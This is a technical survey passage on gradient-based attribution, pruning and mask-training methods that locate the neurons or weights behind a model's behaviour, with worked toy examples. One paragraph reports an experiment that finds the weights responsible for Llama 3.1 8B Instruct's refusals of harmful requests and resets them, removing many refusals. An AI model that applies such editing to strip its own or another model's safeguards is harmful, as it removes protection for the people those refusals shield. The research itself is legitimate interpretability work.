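where $a_i$ and $r_i$ are the neuron's activations on the two unblended sentences. They set $T$ to 5.

Unlike conductance, the EAP-IG formula gives every gradient the same weight, even at points where the neuron isn't changing. Suppose a neuron stays at 0 for the first half of the path and then rises steadily to 1, and that the metric is the square of its activation. The metric rises by 1, as conductance correctly gives, but the EAP-IG formula gives 0.5 because half of the gradients it averages come from the stretch where the neuron stays at 0. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) call the formula technically incorrect for this reason, but they found that it agreed closely with conductance on a benchmark of language-model tasks.

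EAP-IG also works with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for which every unit's one-shot score is zero. The gradient is zero only at the intact sentence, so the other four blends still contribute to the score. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, including subject-verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues found that the connections EAP-IG selected preserved the behaviour as well as or better than those chosen by attribution patching. Connections chosen by actual patching sometimes did better than both. An alternative that blends the outputs of internal components instead of the words performed about as well but took longer, because the computation it needs grows with the number of layers.

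Expected gradients replaces the evenly spaced points with a single random point for each example. For the saturated unit, a single random gradient lies between 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.58. Averaging over 100 such examples reduces the standard deviation to about 0.06. One backward pass per example is therefore enough when there are many examples, and the saved computation can be used to cover more sentences.

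*SInGE* (Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues, 2022) brought the idea back to pruning. The method shrinks one neuron's weights towards zero in small steps, and at each step it multiplies the size of the weights by the size of the gradient. The neuron's score is the sum of these products. The method removes the lowest-scoring neuron in a layer, then scores the others again. Because sizes are never negative, opposite effects cannot cancel, and the score behaves like an upper limit on the change that removal could cause. The score therefore omits the sign of the effect, as SNIP's absolute values do.

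Yvinec and colleagues compared scores with and without a path on a small image network, and their results suggest that the path matters most under heavy pruning. The intact network had an accuracy of 93.5%. With 75% of the parameters removed and no retraining, accuracy was 93.2% using the path score and 92.4% using the same product without a path. With 90% removed, accuracy was 85.4% with the path and 10.0% without it, which is chance level for ten classes. They also plotted the gradients of individual neurons as the neurons' weights shrank, and some gradients rose sharply from a low start, as expected if the neurons had been saturated.

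### The dispute over knowledge neurons

The best-known use of a one-neuron path is the search for "knowledge neurons", which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2022 as the places where a language model stores facts. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, restate the method and test it on grammar. With $P(a)$ for the probability of the right word when the neuron's activation is $a$, the score is

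$$a_i\int_0^1 P'(\gamma a_i)\,d\gamma = P(a_i)-P(0).$$

The right-hand side is the drop in probability from setting the neuron to zero. When Dai and colleagues set the chosen neurons to zero and the probability of the right answer fell, they were largely confirming their selection rule.

The method keeps neurons that reach at least 20% of the highest score on a large enough share of the prompts. It starts with a share of 70% and adjusts it until two to five neurons remain. Because the procedure sets this range in advance, the small number of neurons is not by itself evidence that a fact occupies only a few neurons.

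Niu and colleagues ran this search in the language model BERT on 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". They found one neuron for singular determiners and another for plural ones. The plural neuron appeared in the results for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun. The singular neuron appeared for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Neither neuron appeared in the results for the opposite grammatical number.

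Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural determiners less likely and most singular ones more likely. The effect extended to words not used in the search, such as "several" and "both". This is better evidence than the drop on "these" and "those", because the selection rule did not guarantee it.

There are two reasons for doubt, and the first concerns localisation. On the determiner tests, editing the selected neurons overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which such edits produced the intended new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. The neurons clearly influence the output, but the rest of the network usually reaches the same answer without them. Their effect could still be sizeable, since the right word can lose much of its lead and still rank first, but the low rate of overturned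 answers counts against the claim that these few neurons carry the behaviour on their own. A path that changes only one neuron would also miss any backups, as in the "or" case.

The second doubt is about what the neurons represent and would remain even if the localisation were perfect. Setting the plural neuron to zero also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical with singular nouns but occurs more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons hold patterns of which words tend to occur together, and that calling these patterns "knowledge" is a mistake. Their evidence fits a frequency pattern better than a strict rule of grammar. Whether such a pattern counts as "knowledge" is partly a question of definition, so attribution scores cannot settle it.

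A high score does not always mean that a neuron is useful either, because the neuron may be driving the model towards a wrong answer. In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) scored neurons by scaling their weights up from zero and measuring the effect on the model's top-ranked answer, whether or not that answer was right. They then pruned high-scoring neurons in a single layer, choosing the layer and the number of neurons by accuracy on ten examples. This raised a Llama 2 model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 44.9% to 49.7%.

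### What completeness costs

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that completeness comes at a price. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls when one feature increases slightly, and has only the attribution scores to go on. Let sensitivity be the chance of recognising a falling output and specificity the chance of recognising a rising one, each for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its scores,

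$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule does better than guessing. "Linear" here means that if the output is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients meets both conditions.

Averaging gradients along a path can hide whether the output rises or falls near the intact state, because the average also includes gradients far from that state. For example, let $f_1(m)=m$ and $f_2(m)=3m-2m^2$ be two functions of a single mask $m$, where $m=1$ is the intact state. Both go from 0 at $m=0$ to 1 at $m=1$, so completeness forces a score of 1 for each. But between 0.8 and 1, $f_1$ rises while $f_2$ falls from 1.12 to 1. The gradient at $m=1$ is 1 for $f_1$ and −1 for $f_2$, so it distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can always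 be used to determine whether an output responds to a feature, provided the change is small enough.

One of the theorem's two premises about the setting is that the reference value lies outside the range the researcher is asking about. This holds when the researcher wants to turn a neuron down a little, but not when they want to switch it off, because the reference is then the state they are asking about. Removing the unit lowers the output by 1 under both $f_1$ and $f_2$, so the score of 1 is correct for both. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out path averages as estimates of ablation's effect. With several units on a joint path, though, a related problem remains even for full removal, since A scores 0.5 whether removing it alone lowers the output by 1 or not at all.

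The other premise is that the model could be almost any function, including one built to defeat the method. Neural networks are flexible enough to satisfy this, but a trained network is one particular function and need not be the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the model's response. Integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on the images. The experiments made small changes to input features, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of switching off internal neurons.

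The knowledge-neuron scores do not generally add up to the total change, so the theorem, which assumes completeness, doesn't formally cover them. They still have the same problem, because each score depends only on the output at the two ends of its path, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ would therefore receive the same score.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then using a method that optimises it directly. Their example is a brute-force test of whether a fairly smooth model responds to a group of ten features, such as the ten pixels of a watermark. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a real response over 90% of the time without false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features in the group, so the approach is impractical for the 131,072 neurons of pythia-1b.

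Training a mask is a more practical way to follow the recommendation. Arora, Acharya and colleagues argue that their mask-training method falls outside the theorem, even though its first training step gives, on average, a weighted form of integrated gradients. They say the method uses scores only to rank units, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing and the sum has no meaning. This defence is weak by itself, because anyone can rank units by integrated gradients and ignore the sum. Their better argument is that the training loss measures the task itself, namely how well the behaviour survives when only the top-ranked units stay on. But falling outside the theorem does not make a method accurate, and a mask trained to preserve a behaviour need not predict the effect of turning a single neuron down slightly.

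## How do iterative methods choose units?

Iterative methods remove or scale down some units, compute new gradients on the changed network and revise their choice. One-shot scores and path averages instead rank all the units before any are removed. Some iterative methods alternate between scoring and removing units, while others train masks by gradient descent. The first step of mask training can reproduce the SNIP score or a form of integrated gradients, so it differs from those methods mainly in its later steps, which use gradients from the changed network.

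### Removal with replacement

A one-shot score estimates the effect of removing one unit while keeping all the others. In *Progressive Skeletonization*, de Jorge, Sanyal and colleagues (2020) point out that this is removal "with replacement", since each unit is in effect put back before the next is scored, and that it misses the effect of removing a group. If only 18 of 131,072 neurons are kept, they end up in a network very different from the one in which they were scored.

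A small example shows the damage. Let the behaviour metric depend on four units:

$$f = m_A + m_B - m_A m_B + 0.3\,m_C + 0.2\,m_D .$$

A and B back each other up, so either one alone contributes 1, while C and D add small independent amounts. The gradient for A is $1-m_B$, which is 0 in the intact network, and the gradient for B is likewise 0. If only one unit can be kept, one-shot scoring therefore keeps C, and the metric falls from 1.5 to 0.3. Keeping A or B would leave it at 1.

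Removing only one unit before recomputing the scores avoids the mistake. A and B tie for last place, so suppose we remove A. B's gradient then rises to 1 because B no longer has a backup. We remove D next, then C, which leaves only B and a metric of 1.

### Iterative SNIP and FORCE

De Jorge and colleagues turn this idea into a new objective for pruning. It keeps SNIP's score but takes the gradients in the network that remains after pruning:

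$$S(c)=\sum_{i:\,c_i=1}\left|\,w_i\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\right|_{c\odot w}\right| ,$$

where $c$ is a list of zeros and ones, and $c\odot w$ stands for the weights after setting the removed ones to zero. This objective is circular, since the scores depend on which weights stay and the choice of weights depends on the scores. Finding the exact maximum would mean computing gradients for every possible subnetwork of the right size.

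De Jorge and colleagues offer two approximations. One, Iterative SNIP, prunes the network in rounds. Each round keeps the highest-scoring remaining weights, on the assumption that gradients change little between rounds, and then recomputes the scores. With a single round, the method is the same as ordinary SNIP.

The other approximation, FORCE (foresight connection sensitivity), lets removed weights return. It sets them to zero but still computes their gradients, and it multiplies each gradient by the weight's original value. A weight that is currently off can therefore score highly and come back in the next round. Applied to the four units above, with a final budget of one, the procedures give these results:

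| Procedure | Units on after each round | Final metric |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot score | C | 0.3 |
| Iterative SNIP, removing one unit per round | B, C, D → B, C → B | 1 |
| Iterative SNIP, going straight to two units and then one | C, D → C | 0.3 |
| FORCE, going straight to two units and then one | C, D → A or B | 1 |

The large first step prunes both backups, A and B. Iterative SNIP cannot restore them, but FORCE can, because each has a gradient of 1 when both are off.

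Letting removed units return also has a flaw. If the final budget were two, FORCE would bring back both A and B, because it scores each with the other off. Another round at the same budget would then give both a score of 0 and remove them again. Something similar may happen in real networks. De Jorge and colleagues observed that the number of weights FORCE removes and recovers first rises to a peak, then falls as the selection settles. With only a few rounds, Iterative SNIP was more likely than FORCE to find the better network.

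The size of each step therefore matters. The schedule that de Jorge and colleagues use removes the same proportion of the remaining weights every time. For $n$ units, a final budget of $k$ and $J$ rounds, the number left after round $j$ is

$$k_j = n\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{j/J}.$$

A schedule that removes the same proportion of neurons each round would need to remove about 2.9% of those remaining to cut pythia-1b from 131,072 neurons to 18 in 300 rounds. That is some 3,800 neurons in the first round and at most one in the last. Removing an equal number each round, about 437, would take a smaller share at the start but would cut the last 455 neurons to 18 in a single round. With only ten rounds, the proportional schedule would remove 59% of the remaining neurons each time, so each gradient would again be computed on a network quite unlike the one left after the removal. De Jorge and colleagues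 also prove that each Iterative SNIP selection is approximately the best among similar selections, but the guarantee weakens as the steps get larger.

### What the pruning experiments test

De Jorge and colleagues got their most striking result with ResNet50, an image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They removed 99.5% of the weights before training. After one-shot SNIP, the network stayed at 10% accuracy, which is chance level. Iterative SNIP raised accuracy to 89% and FORCE raised it to 90%, and a few rounds were enough for most of the gain.

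Part of that gain may come from extra data, because the iterative methods use a fresh batch of images in every round. At 99% sparsity, one-shot SNIP's accuracy also rose from 10% to almost 90% when it averaged its gradients over many batches. But extra data doesn't explain the whole gain, because with 99.9% of the weights removed, the one-shot methods fell back to near chance while both iterative methods still exceeded 80%.

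Like the original SNIP results, these experiments test whether a pruned network can learn, not whether a method finds the units behind a behaviour. In one comparison, removing weights at random, which locates no units, worked almost as well as the best method. The comparison used ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. With 95% of ResNet50's weights removed, accuracy after training was 59.0% for FORCE, 57.2% for random removal, 54.7% for Iterative SNIP and 44.3% for one-shot SNIP.

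Re-scoring does not improve pruning with every score. When De Jorge and colleagues repeatedly applied GRASP, another gradient-based pruning score, the networks could no longer learn after a few rounds.

The argument about gradients from the wrong network also applies to trained models, since it concerns any function whose units interact. FORCE's objective is less suitable for them because it selects a subnetwork whose loss is highly sensitive to its weights, which is useful before training. Locating a behaviour requires finding a subnetwork that already performs it, which mask optimisation aims to do directly.

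### Training a mask

A mask learner freezes the model's weights and trains only the masks. In the version by Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, each training step runs the model on a pair of inputs. One input might be "The war started in 1950 and ended in 19" and the other the same sentence with 1901 as the starting year. The contrasting sentence supplies the reference values. Gradient descent then lowers

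$$\ell(m) + \lambda \sum_i P(m_i \neq 0) .$$

The first term is the task loss, here the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of the intact and masked models. The second is a sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Without the penalty, leaving every unit on would minimise the loss, because the divergence would be zero.

The natural penalty would be the number of units that are not fully off, but this count has no useful gradient because it stays constant until a mask reaches exactly zero and then jumps. The sum of the mask values has a gradient, but it does not measure how many units are still on. Ten masks at 0.1 have the same sum as one mask at 1, even though ten units are still passing on some information.

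Intermediate mask values also cause a problem at the end of training, when the method must either include or exclude each unit. A mask of 0.4 may work well while the rest of the network is adjusting to it, but rounding it to 0 or 1 changes the network. Li and Janson note that training the mask values directly can get stuck at intermediate values. The common remedy is to make the masks random during training and learn their distribution instead.

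### Hard-concrete gates

The hard-concrete distribution, which Haider and colleagues use, gives every unit a trainable number $\log\alpha_i$. At each step the gate draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u-\log(1-u)+\log\alpha_i}{\beta}\right),\qquad m_i=\min\big(1,\max(0,\;(\zeta-\gamma)s_i+\gamma)\big).$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the gate's values concentrate near those two ends. The constants $\gamma$, just below 0, and $\zeta$, just above 1, stretch this range so that clipping can then set values below 0 to exactly 0 and values above 1 to exactly 1.

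When $\gamma=-0.1$, $\zeta=1.1$ and $\beta=1$, a gate with $\log\alpha=0$ is exactly 0 in about 8% of draws, exactly 1 in another 8%, and between 0 and 1 in the rest. A gate with $\log\alpha=3$ is exactly 1 in 65% of draws and exactly 0 in 0.5%.

The randomness solves both problems. The chance that a gate is not exactly zero is

$$P(m_i\neq 0)=\sigma\!\left(\log\alpha_i-\beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right),$$

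which changes smoothly with $\log\alpha_i$. Adding this up over all units gives the expected number of units on, so the penalty now has a gradient and still counts units. Draws between 0 and 1 carry the gradient of the task loss, while clipped draws carry none. A gate that is usually shut still opens partway now and then, and if the unit helps, its $\log\alpha$ rises.

Random gates also avoid a problem with one-shot scores based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose gradient is zero when the masked model matches the intact one. With thousands of gates open by different amounts, the two models almost never match.

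After training, Haider and colleagues binarise each gate, keeping the unit if $\log\alpha_i>\beta\log(-\gamma/\zeta)$ and removing it otherwise. The condition means the gate was more likely to be above zero than exactly zero. Whole blocks and attention heads have gates too, so a neuron is also removed if its MLP block is removed.

This rule can switch a unit fully on even though it was nearly off for most of training. With the constants above, this happens to a unit whose gate has $\log\alpha=-2$. The gate is above zero in 60% of draws, but its median value is only 0.04. The training loss therefore isn't enough to show how well the final set works, and a separate test is needed with all masks at exactly 0 or 1.

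Node Pruning, which Arora and colleagues use as a baseline, also relies on hard-concrete gates. Despite the name, it is not the method of Haider and colleagues but an extension of Edge Pruning, an earlier method for connections. Instead of a fixed $\lambda$, it has a target share of units to switch off. Its penalty is

$$\lambda_1(q-\hat q)+\lambda_2(q-\hat q)^2 ,$$

where $q$ is the target and $\hat q$ the current estimate. The model's masks descend on this loss while the two multipliers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ ascend on it. As long as too many units are on, the multipliers grow and push harder. The penalty comes in gradually over the first 83% of training, so that the gates can respond to the task before the pressure to close reaches full strength.

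Li and Janson propose a different distribution in their method, uniform gradient sampling, which they apply to connections. Each connection has an estimated probability $\theta$ of belonging to the final set. With $w=\theta(1-\theta)$, its mask is

- a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, with probability $w$;
- exactly 1, with probability $\theta-w/2$;
- exactly 0, with probability $1-\theta-w/2$.

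Only fractional draws contribute to the task gradient. A quarter of the draws are fractional at $\theta=0.5$, but only 9% are at $\theta=0.9$, so the search focuses less on connections whose status is nearly settled.

Because the mask values are evenly spread, the task gradient for a connection works like a path average for that connection alone, and on average equals the full effect of switching it on. The other masks take random values instead of all being set to 1, and these values shift towards the subnetworks that training currently favours.

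Methods that use either kind of random mask can also learn reference values while training the mask. Li and Janson train their optimal constants together with the masks because the constants that do the least damage depend on which connections remain. A procedure that tests candidate sets one by one would have to find new constants for each set.

### Annealed sigmoids and straight-through gradients

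Differentiable binary masking (DBM) pushes each unit's mask towards 0 or 1 without using random gates. In the simple version that Arora and colleagues test, a unit with trainable score $s_i$ has the mask $\sigma(s_i/\tau)$, and the temperature $\tau$ falls from 50 to 0.1 during training. An optional penalty on the average mask value keeps the number of selected units small.

At the starting temperature, every mask is close to 0.5. A unit with a score of 2 starts with a mask of 0.51, which rises to 0.88 at a temperature of 1 and to almost exactly 1 at the final temperature of 0.1. A unit with a score of 0.05 would still have a mask of 0.62 at the end, so units near the boundary can finish without being clearly kept or removed. For units with scores far from 0, the mask's gradient shrinks to nearly zero as the temperature falls, which makes early decisions hard to reverse.

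Straight-through estimation keeps the masks at exactly 0 or 1 throughout. The forward pass might switch on the $k$ highest-scoring units and switch off the rest. The gradient of the masks with respect to the scores is then zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change in a score rarely changes which units are selected. The backward pass therefore substitutes the derivative of a smoother function. In the simplest case, it treats each mask as equal to its score, so the gradient for the score is $\partial\ell/\partial m_i$ at the current masks.

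FORCE uses the same derivative as a straight-through learner, including for units that are off. FORCE takes the absolute value and starts afresh in every round, whereas a straight-through learner adds up signed gradients over many steps, so its final rank for a unit reflects the unit's effect in many different subnetworks. The drawback is that the gradient describes a small change in a mask value, while the forward pass can only switch that value between 0 and 1.

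### Training for every budget at once

A penalty or target gives one set for one budget, and a different budget needs another training run. Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, learns a ranking that should work at every budget. It has no sparsity penalty. All scores start at 0, and each training step does the following:

1. Draw a budget $k$ at random between 1 and $n-1$, and draw a pair of contrasting inputs.
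2. Find the number $c_k$ for which the masks $m_i=\sigma(s_i+c_k)$ add up to exactly $k$.
3. Run the model with these masks and compute the loss, such as minus the logit difference.
4. Update the scores by gradient descent.

The masks in step 2 form a sigmoid top-k mask. Adding the same $c_k$ to every score raises or lowers all the masks together until the total is right. Repeated halving of an interval finds $c_k$ quickly, because the total always rises with it. For three units the masks look like this:

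| Score | Mask with a budget of 1 | Mask with a budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Every mask value rises with the budget, and the units' order never changes, so each smaller set is contained in the larger ones. A hard cut-off makes the final selection by keeping the $k$ highest-scoring units.

Nesting can rule out the best set at some sizes. Suppose the metric is $m_Am_B+0.3\,m_C$. The best single unit is C, but the best pair is A and B, so no ranking can give both. Iterative SNIP has the same limitation, because it never brings a unit back. In practice, this may matter little. Arora and colleagues trained DBM and Node Pruning separately at several sparsity levels on whole attention heads and MLP blocks, without requiring the sets to nest. On average, 97% of the units in a smaller DBM set also appeared in the larger ones. For Node Pruning,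 the figure was 90%. The overlap could be different for single neurons.

The distribution of budgets determines which set sizes get the most training. With a uniform draw over the neurons of pythia-1b, only 1% of steps have a budget of 1% of the neurons or less. A log-uniform draw, which makes every doubling of the budget equally likely, raises that share to 61%. This suits a search for a very small set. Arora and colleagues found that it generally improved small sets of neurons but made larger ones somewhat worse.

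They also tried hard masks with straight-through gradients. Soft masks worked best overall for heads and MLP blocks, where hard masks sometimes produced badly wrong rankings. For connections, hard masks did as well or slightly better.

### What the first training step computes

Consider any learner that sets each mask by a function of a score, $m_i=h(s_i)$. The chain rule gives the gradient for the score:

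$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial s_i}=h'(s_i)\,\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial m_i}.$$

If all the masks start at 1, the second factor is the signed SNIP score for a weight, or the input-times-gradient score for a neuron. The first factor is the slope of the gate. Gradient descent then moves each score by

$$\Delta s_i=-\eta\,h'(s_i)\left.\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial m_i}\right|_{m=1},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. When all units start with the same score, they share the same slope, so the ranking after one step is exactly the signed one-shot ranking. A sparsity penalty pushes every unit down equally at this point and doesn't affect the order. If training stopped there, the elaborate method would have found nothing that a single backward pass doesn't give.

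The slope of the mask with respect to its score determines how far the first step goes. A sigmoid mask reaches 1 only for an infinite score, and its slope is $m(1-m)$, which is 0.25 at a mask of 0.5 but about 0.01 at 0.99. A sigmoid mask that starts close to the intact network therefore changes very slowly at first. Straight-through estimation with the simplest substitute uses a slope of 1, so it can start with every unit on without shrinking the first step.

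Matryoshka Attribution starts elsewhere. With all scores equal, every mask is $t=k/n$, the budget as a share of the units, and a random budget puts the first step at a random point between everything off and everything on. Let $g_i(t)$ be the gradient $\partial\ell/\partial m_i$ with all masks at $t$, and $\bar g(t)$ its average over the units. Raising one score also lowers $c_k$, because the masks must still add up to $k$, so every other mask drops a little. Working this through gives

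$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial s_i}=t(1-t)\,\big(g_i(t)-\bar g(t)\big).$$

The factor $t(1-t)$ is the slope of the sigmoid, and the subtraction of $\bar g$ comes from the fixed total. With uniform budgets, averaging over $t$ turns this into an integral along the path from 0 to 1. Arora and colleagues prove that the expected score after the first step of ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is

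$$\mathbb{E}[s_i]=-\frac{\eta}{6}\left(\text{IG}_i^{\rho}-\frac1n\sum_j\text{IG}_j^{\rho}\right)+O(1/n),\qquad \text{IG}_i^{\rho}=\int_0^1 \rho(t)\,g_i(t)\,dt,$$

with the weight $\rho(t)=6t(1-t)$. The 6 makes the weights average to 1, and the error term shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. If the loss is minus the logit difference, the minus sign cancels and helpful units get high scores.

Apart from the weight, this is the version of integrated gradients in which all the masks rise together. Subtracting the average shifts every score equally and so preserves the ranking, but the weight can change it. The weight is 1.5 at the midpoint, 0.54 at $t=0.9$ and 0 at both ends, so the intact network, the only point SNIP uses, has no weight. For example, a unit whose effect is $m^{10}$ acts mainly near the intact end, where the weight is low, so the weighted version scores it 0.45, compared with 1 under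 plain integrated gradients.

Other budget distributions give other weights. The log-uniform draw gives the weight $2(1-t)$, which is larger at the end where most units are off, and a suitable distribution reproduces plain integrated gradients. A single first step is much noisier than the average in the theorem because it uses only one budget and one pair of inputs.

### What later steps add

After the first step, the masks differ from unit to unit, and the gradient for a score becomes

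$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial s_i}=\sigma'_i\left(g_i-\frac{\sum_j\sigma'_j\,g_j}{\sum_j\sigma'_j}\right),$$

where $\sigma'_i=m_i(1-m_i)$ is the slope of unit $i$'s mask and $g_i$ is now the gradient at the current masks. Integrated gradients always moves along a line on which all units are equally on. Later training steps instead take gradients in networks where high-ranked units are mostly on and low-ranked ones mostly off, which is much closer to the networks that the final ranking will produce. The slope also concentrates the updates on units near the current cut-off, where a change in rank would alter the selected set.

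Iterative methods treat the units in "or" and "and" behaviours differently. Suppose unit A has moved slightly ahead of unit B, so that A's mask is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. In the "or" case, where either unit is enough, A's gradient of the metric is $1-m_B=0.6$ and B's is $1-m_A=0.4$, so A's lead grows until it ranks well above B. In the "and" case, where the behaviour needs both units, A's gradient is $m_B=0.4$ and B's is $m_A=0.6$, so B catches up and the two end up with similar masks. Integrated gradients gives both units a score of 0.5 in both cases.

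An experiment on refusals suggests that the later steps matter in real models too. Arora and colleagues looked for the weight changes that make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refuse harmful requests. Their units were rows of the weight matrices, and the reference values were the same rows in the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Refusal depends on the whole answer rather than a single token, so they had the masked model write answers, scored them with a judge model, and used reinforcement learning to turn the scores into gradients for the masks.

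They then used either Matryoshka Attribution or expected gradients, with the same loss, to choose 1% of the weights and reset them to their base values. Both methods removed many refusals, but Matryoshka Attribution removed more and did less damage elsewhere. The model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 74.7 to 71.7 with Matryoshka Attribution and to 47.5 with expected gradients. A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern. The comparison is between whole procedures, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the extra steps, but the difference is hard to explain if training only repeated what a path average already gives.

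### Why the optimiser matters

The first-step theorem assumes SGD, which moves each score in proportion to its gradient. Many mask learners use Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. On the first step that estimate comes from the current gradient alone, so a score with gradient $g$ moves by

$$\Delta s=-\eta\,\frac{g}{|g|+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If $\epsilon$ is much smaller than $|g|$, the fraction is almost exactly 1 or −1, and only the sign of the gradient survives.

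If two neurons have gradients of 0.001 and 0.00001, both move by almost the full learning rate when $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, a common default. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the first moves about 91 times as far as the second. With the tiny $\epsilon$, a unit's expected score after one step depends on how much of the path it spends above the average unit, not on how far above the average it is. With a large $\epsilon$, the expected score again follows the path-weighted integrated gradient, with an effective learning rate of $\eta/\epsilon$.

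Gradient signs alone are a poor guide when most units barely matter, because a neuron with a negligible effect can move as far as an important one. This may be why Arora and colleagues found that Adam with the default $\epsilon$ did worse than SGD on single neurons, mainly in small sets, but saw no such problem when they ranked whole heads and MLP blocks. In their arithmetic tests, raising $\epsilon$ to 0.01 closed the gap, and with longer training Adam then did better than SGD on larger sets.

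## When does each method register non-linear contributions?

A neuron's effect can be non-linear in two ways. The metric may change at an uneven rate as the neuron's own mask falls from 1 to 0 (curvature), or the neuron's effect may depend on which other units are on (interaction). Averaging gradients along a path accounts for curvature, and recomputing scores after each removal accounts for one common form of interaction, but neither method covers every case.

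### Curvature and interaction

Write $d_i=1-m_i$ for how far unit $i$ is below fully on. Near the intact network, the behaviour metric is approximately

$$f(m)\approx f(1,\dots,1)-\sum_i g_i d_i+\tfrac12\sum_i H_{ii}d_i^2+\sum_{i<j}H_{ij}d_id_j .$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for unit $i$'s mask at the intact network, $H_{ii}$ is how fast that gradient changes with the unit's own mask, and $H_{ij}$ is how fast it changes with the mask of unit $j$. A one-shot score uses only $g_i$. The effect of switching off unit $i$ alone also depends on $H_{ii}$, but not on the cross terms $H_{ij}$, because every other $d_j$ is zero. The cross terms matter when many units are switched off together, as they are under a small budget.

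Zhang and Wang's second-order correction for attribution patching adds only the $H_{ii}$ term. They leave out the cross terms because the number of extra passes needed to measure them would grow with the square of the number of units.

Whether a non-linearity counts as curvature or interaction depends on the choice of unit. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) gives an example in which a value $X=3$ feeds two intermediate values, $4X=12$ and $5X=15$, and the network multiplies them to get 180. This is an interaction if the units are the two intermediate values, but curvature if the unit is $X$, because the output is $20X^2$. The gradient with respect to $X$ is 120, and multiplying it by 3 gives 360, twice the true effect of setting $X$ to zero. Averaging the gradient along the path from $X=0$ to $X=3$ before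 multiplying gives the correct 180.

Transformers multiply quantities this way in several places, including inside attention. Edin and colleagues halve the gradient at those points, which also gives 180 here. They concede that halving is too coarse when a component contributes more to one factor than the other.

### Two copies of the same unit

Suppose the behaviour metric is

$$f=m_1+m_2-m_1m_2+0.1\,m_3 .$$

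Units 1 and 2 are copies, so either one contributes 1 and adding the other contributes nothing more. Unit 3 contributes 0.1 on its own. The function is linear in each mask when the others are held fixed, so every one-shot score equals the exact effect of switching off that unit alone. All the mistakes below therefore come from interactions between units, and replacing the gradients with actual single-unit ablations would not correct them.

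The gradients are $1-m_2$, $1-m_1$ and 0.1. The four procedures then choose as follows:

| Procedure | Scores of units 1, 2, 3 | Kept with a budget of 1 | Metric | Kept with a budget of 2 | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot score | 0, 0, 0.1 | Unit 3 | 0.1 | One copy and unit 3 | 1.1 |
| Path average | 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | One copy | 1 | Both copies | 1 |
| Re-scoring after each removal | 0, 0, 0.1, then 1 and 0.1 | One copy | 1 | One copy and unit 3 | 1.1 |
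| Mask optimisation | None | One copy | 1 | One copy and unit 3 | 1.1 |

As in the previous section's four-unit example, the one-shot score keeps a minor unit instead of a copy when the budget is one. With a budget of two, it succeeds by luck, because unit 3 takes one place and the other goes to one of two units tied at a score of zero.

The path average's score of 0.5 is enough to rank a copy first. Once one copy is in the set, the other adds 0. Re-scoring can capture this change, whereas a fixed ranking keeps the second copy's original score.

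For mask optimisation, suppose training increases $f-\lambda(m_1+m_2+m_3)$ by gradient ascent, with each mask confined to the range from 0 to 1. The copies' masks then change at the rates

$$\dot m_1=1-m_2-\lambda,\qquad \dot m_2=1-m_1-\lambda .$$

With a penalty $\lambda$ of 0.05, both masks stop changing when they equal 0.95, and rounding at that point would keep both copies. This balance is unstable, however. Subtracting one mask's rate of change from the other's shows that the gap $m_1-m_2$ grows at a rate equal to its own size, so it widens unless it is exactly zero. With a step size of 0.01, a gap of 0.001 reaches 0.1 after about 460 steps. One mask then reaches 1, and the penalty slowly pushes the other to 0.

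The result is one copy and unit 3, the best possible pair. Raising the penalty to 0.2 also removes unit 3 and leaves the best single unit. Which copy survives depends on the starting values and the noise in training, so repeated runs can keep different copies even when each finds a best set.

### A pair that is useless apart

Now suppose that two units work only together:

$$f=m_1m_2+0.7\,m_3 .$$

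For the output $m_1 m_2 + 0.7 m_3$, the gradients with respect to $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ are $m_2$, $m_1$ and 0.7. The best single unit is unit 3, with an output of 0.7, but the best pair is units 1 and 2, with an output of 1. No fixed ranking can therefore select the best units for both a one-unit and a two-unit budget.

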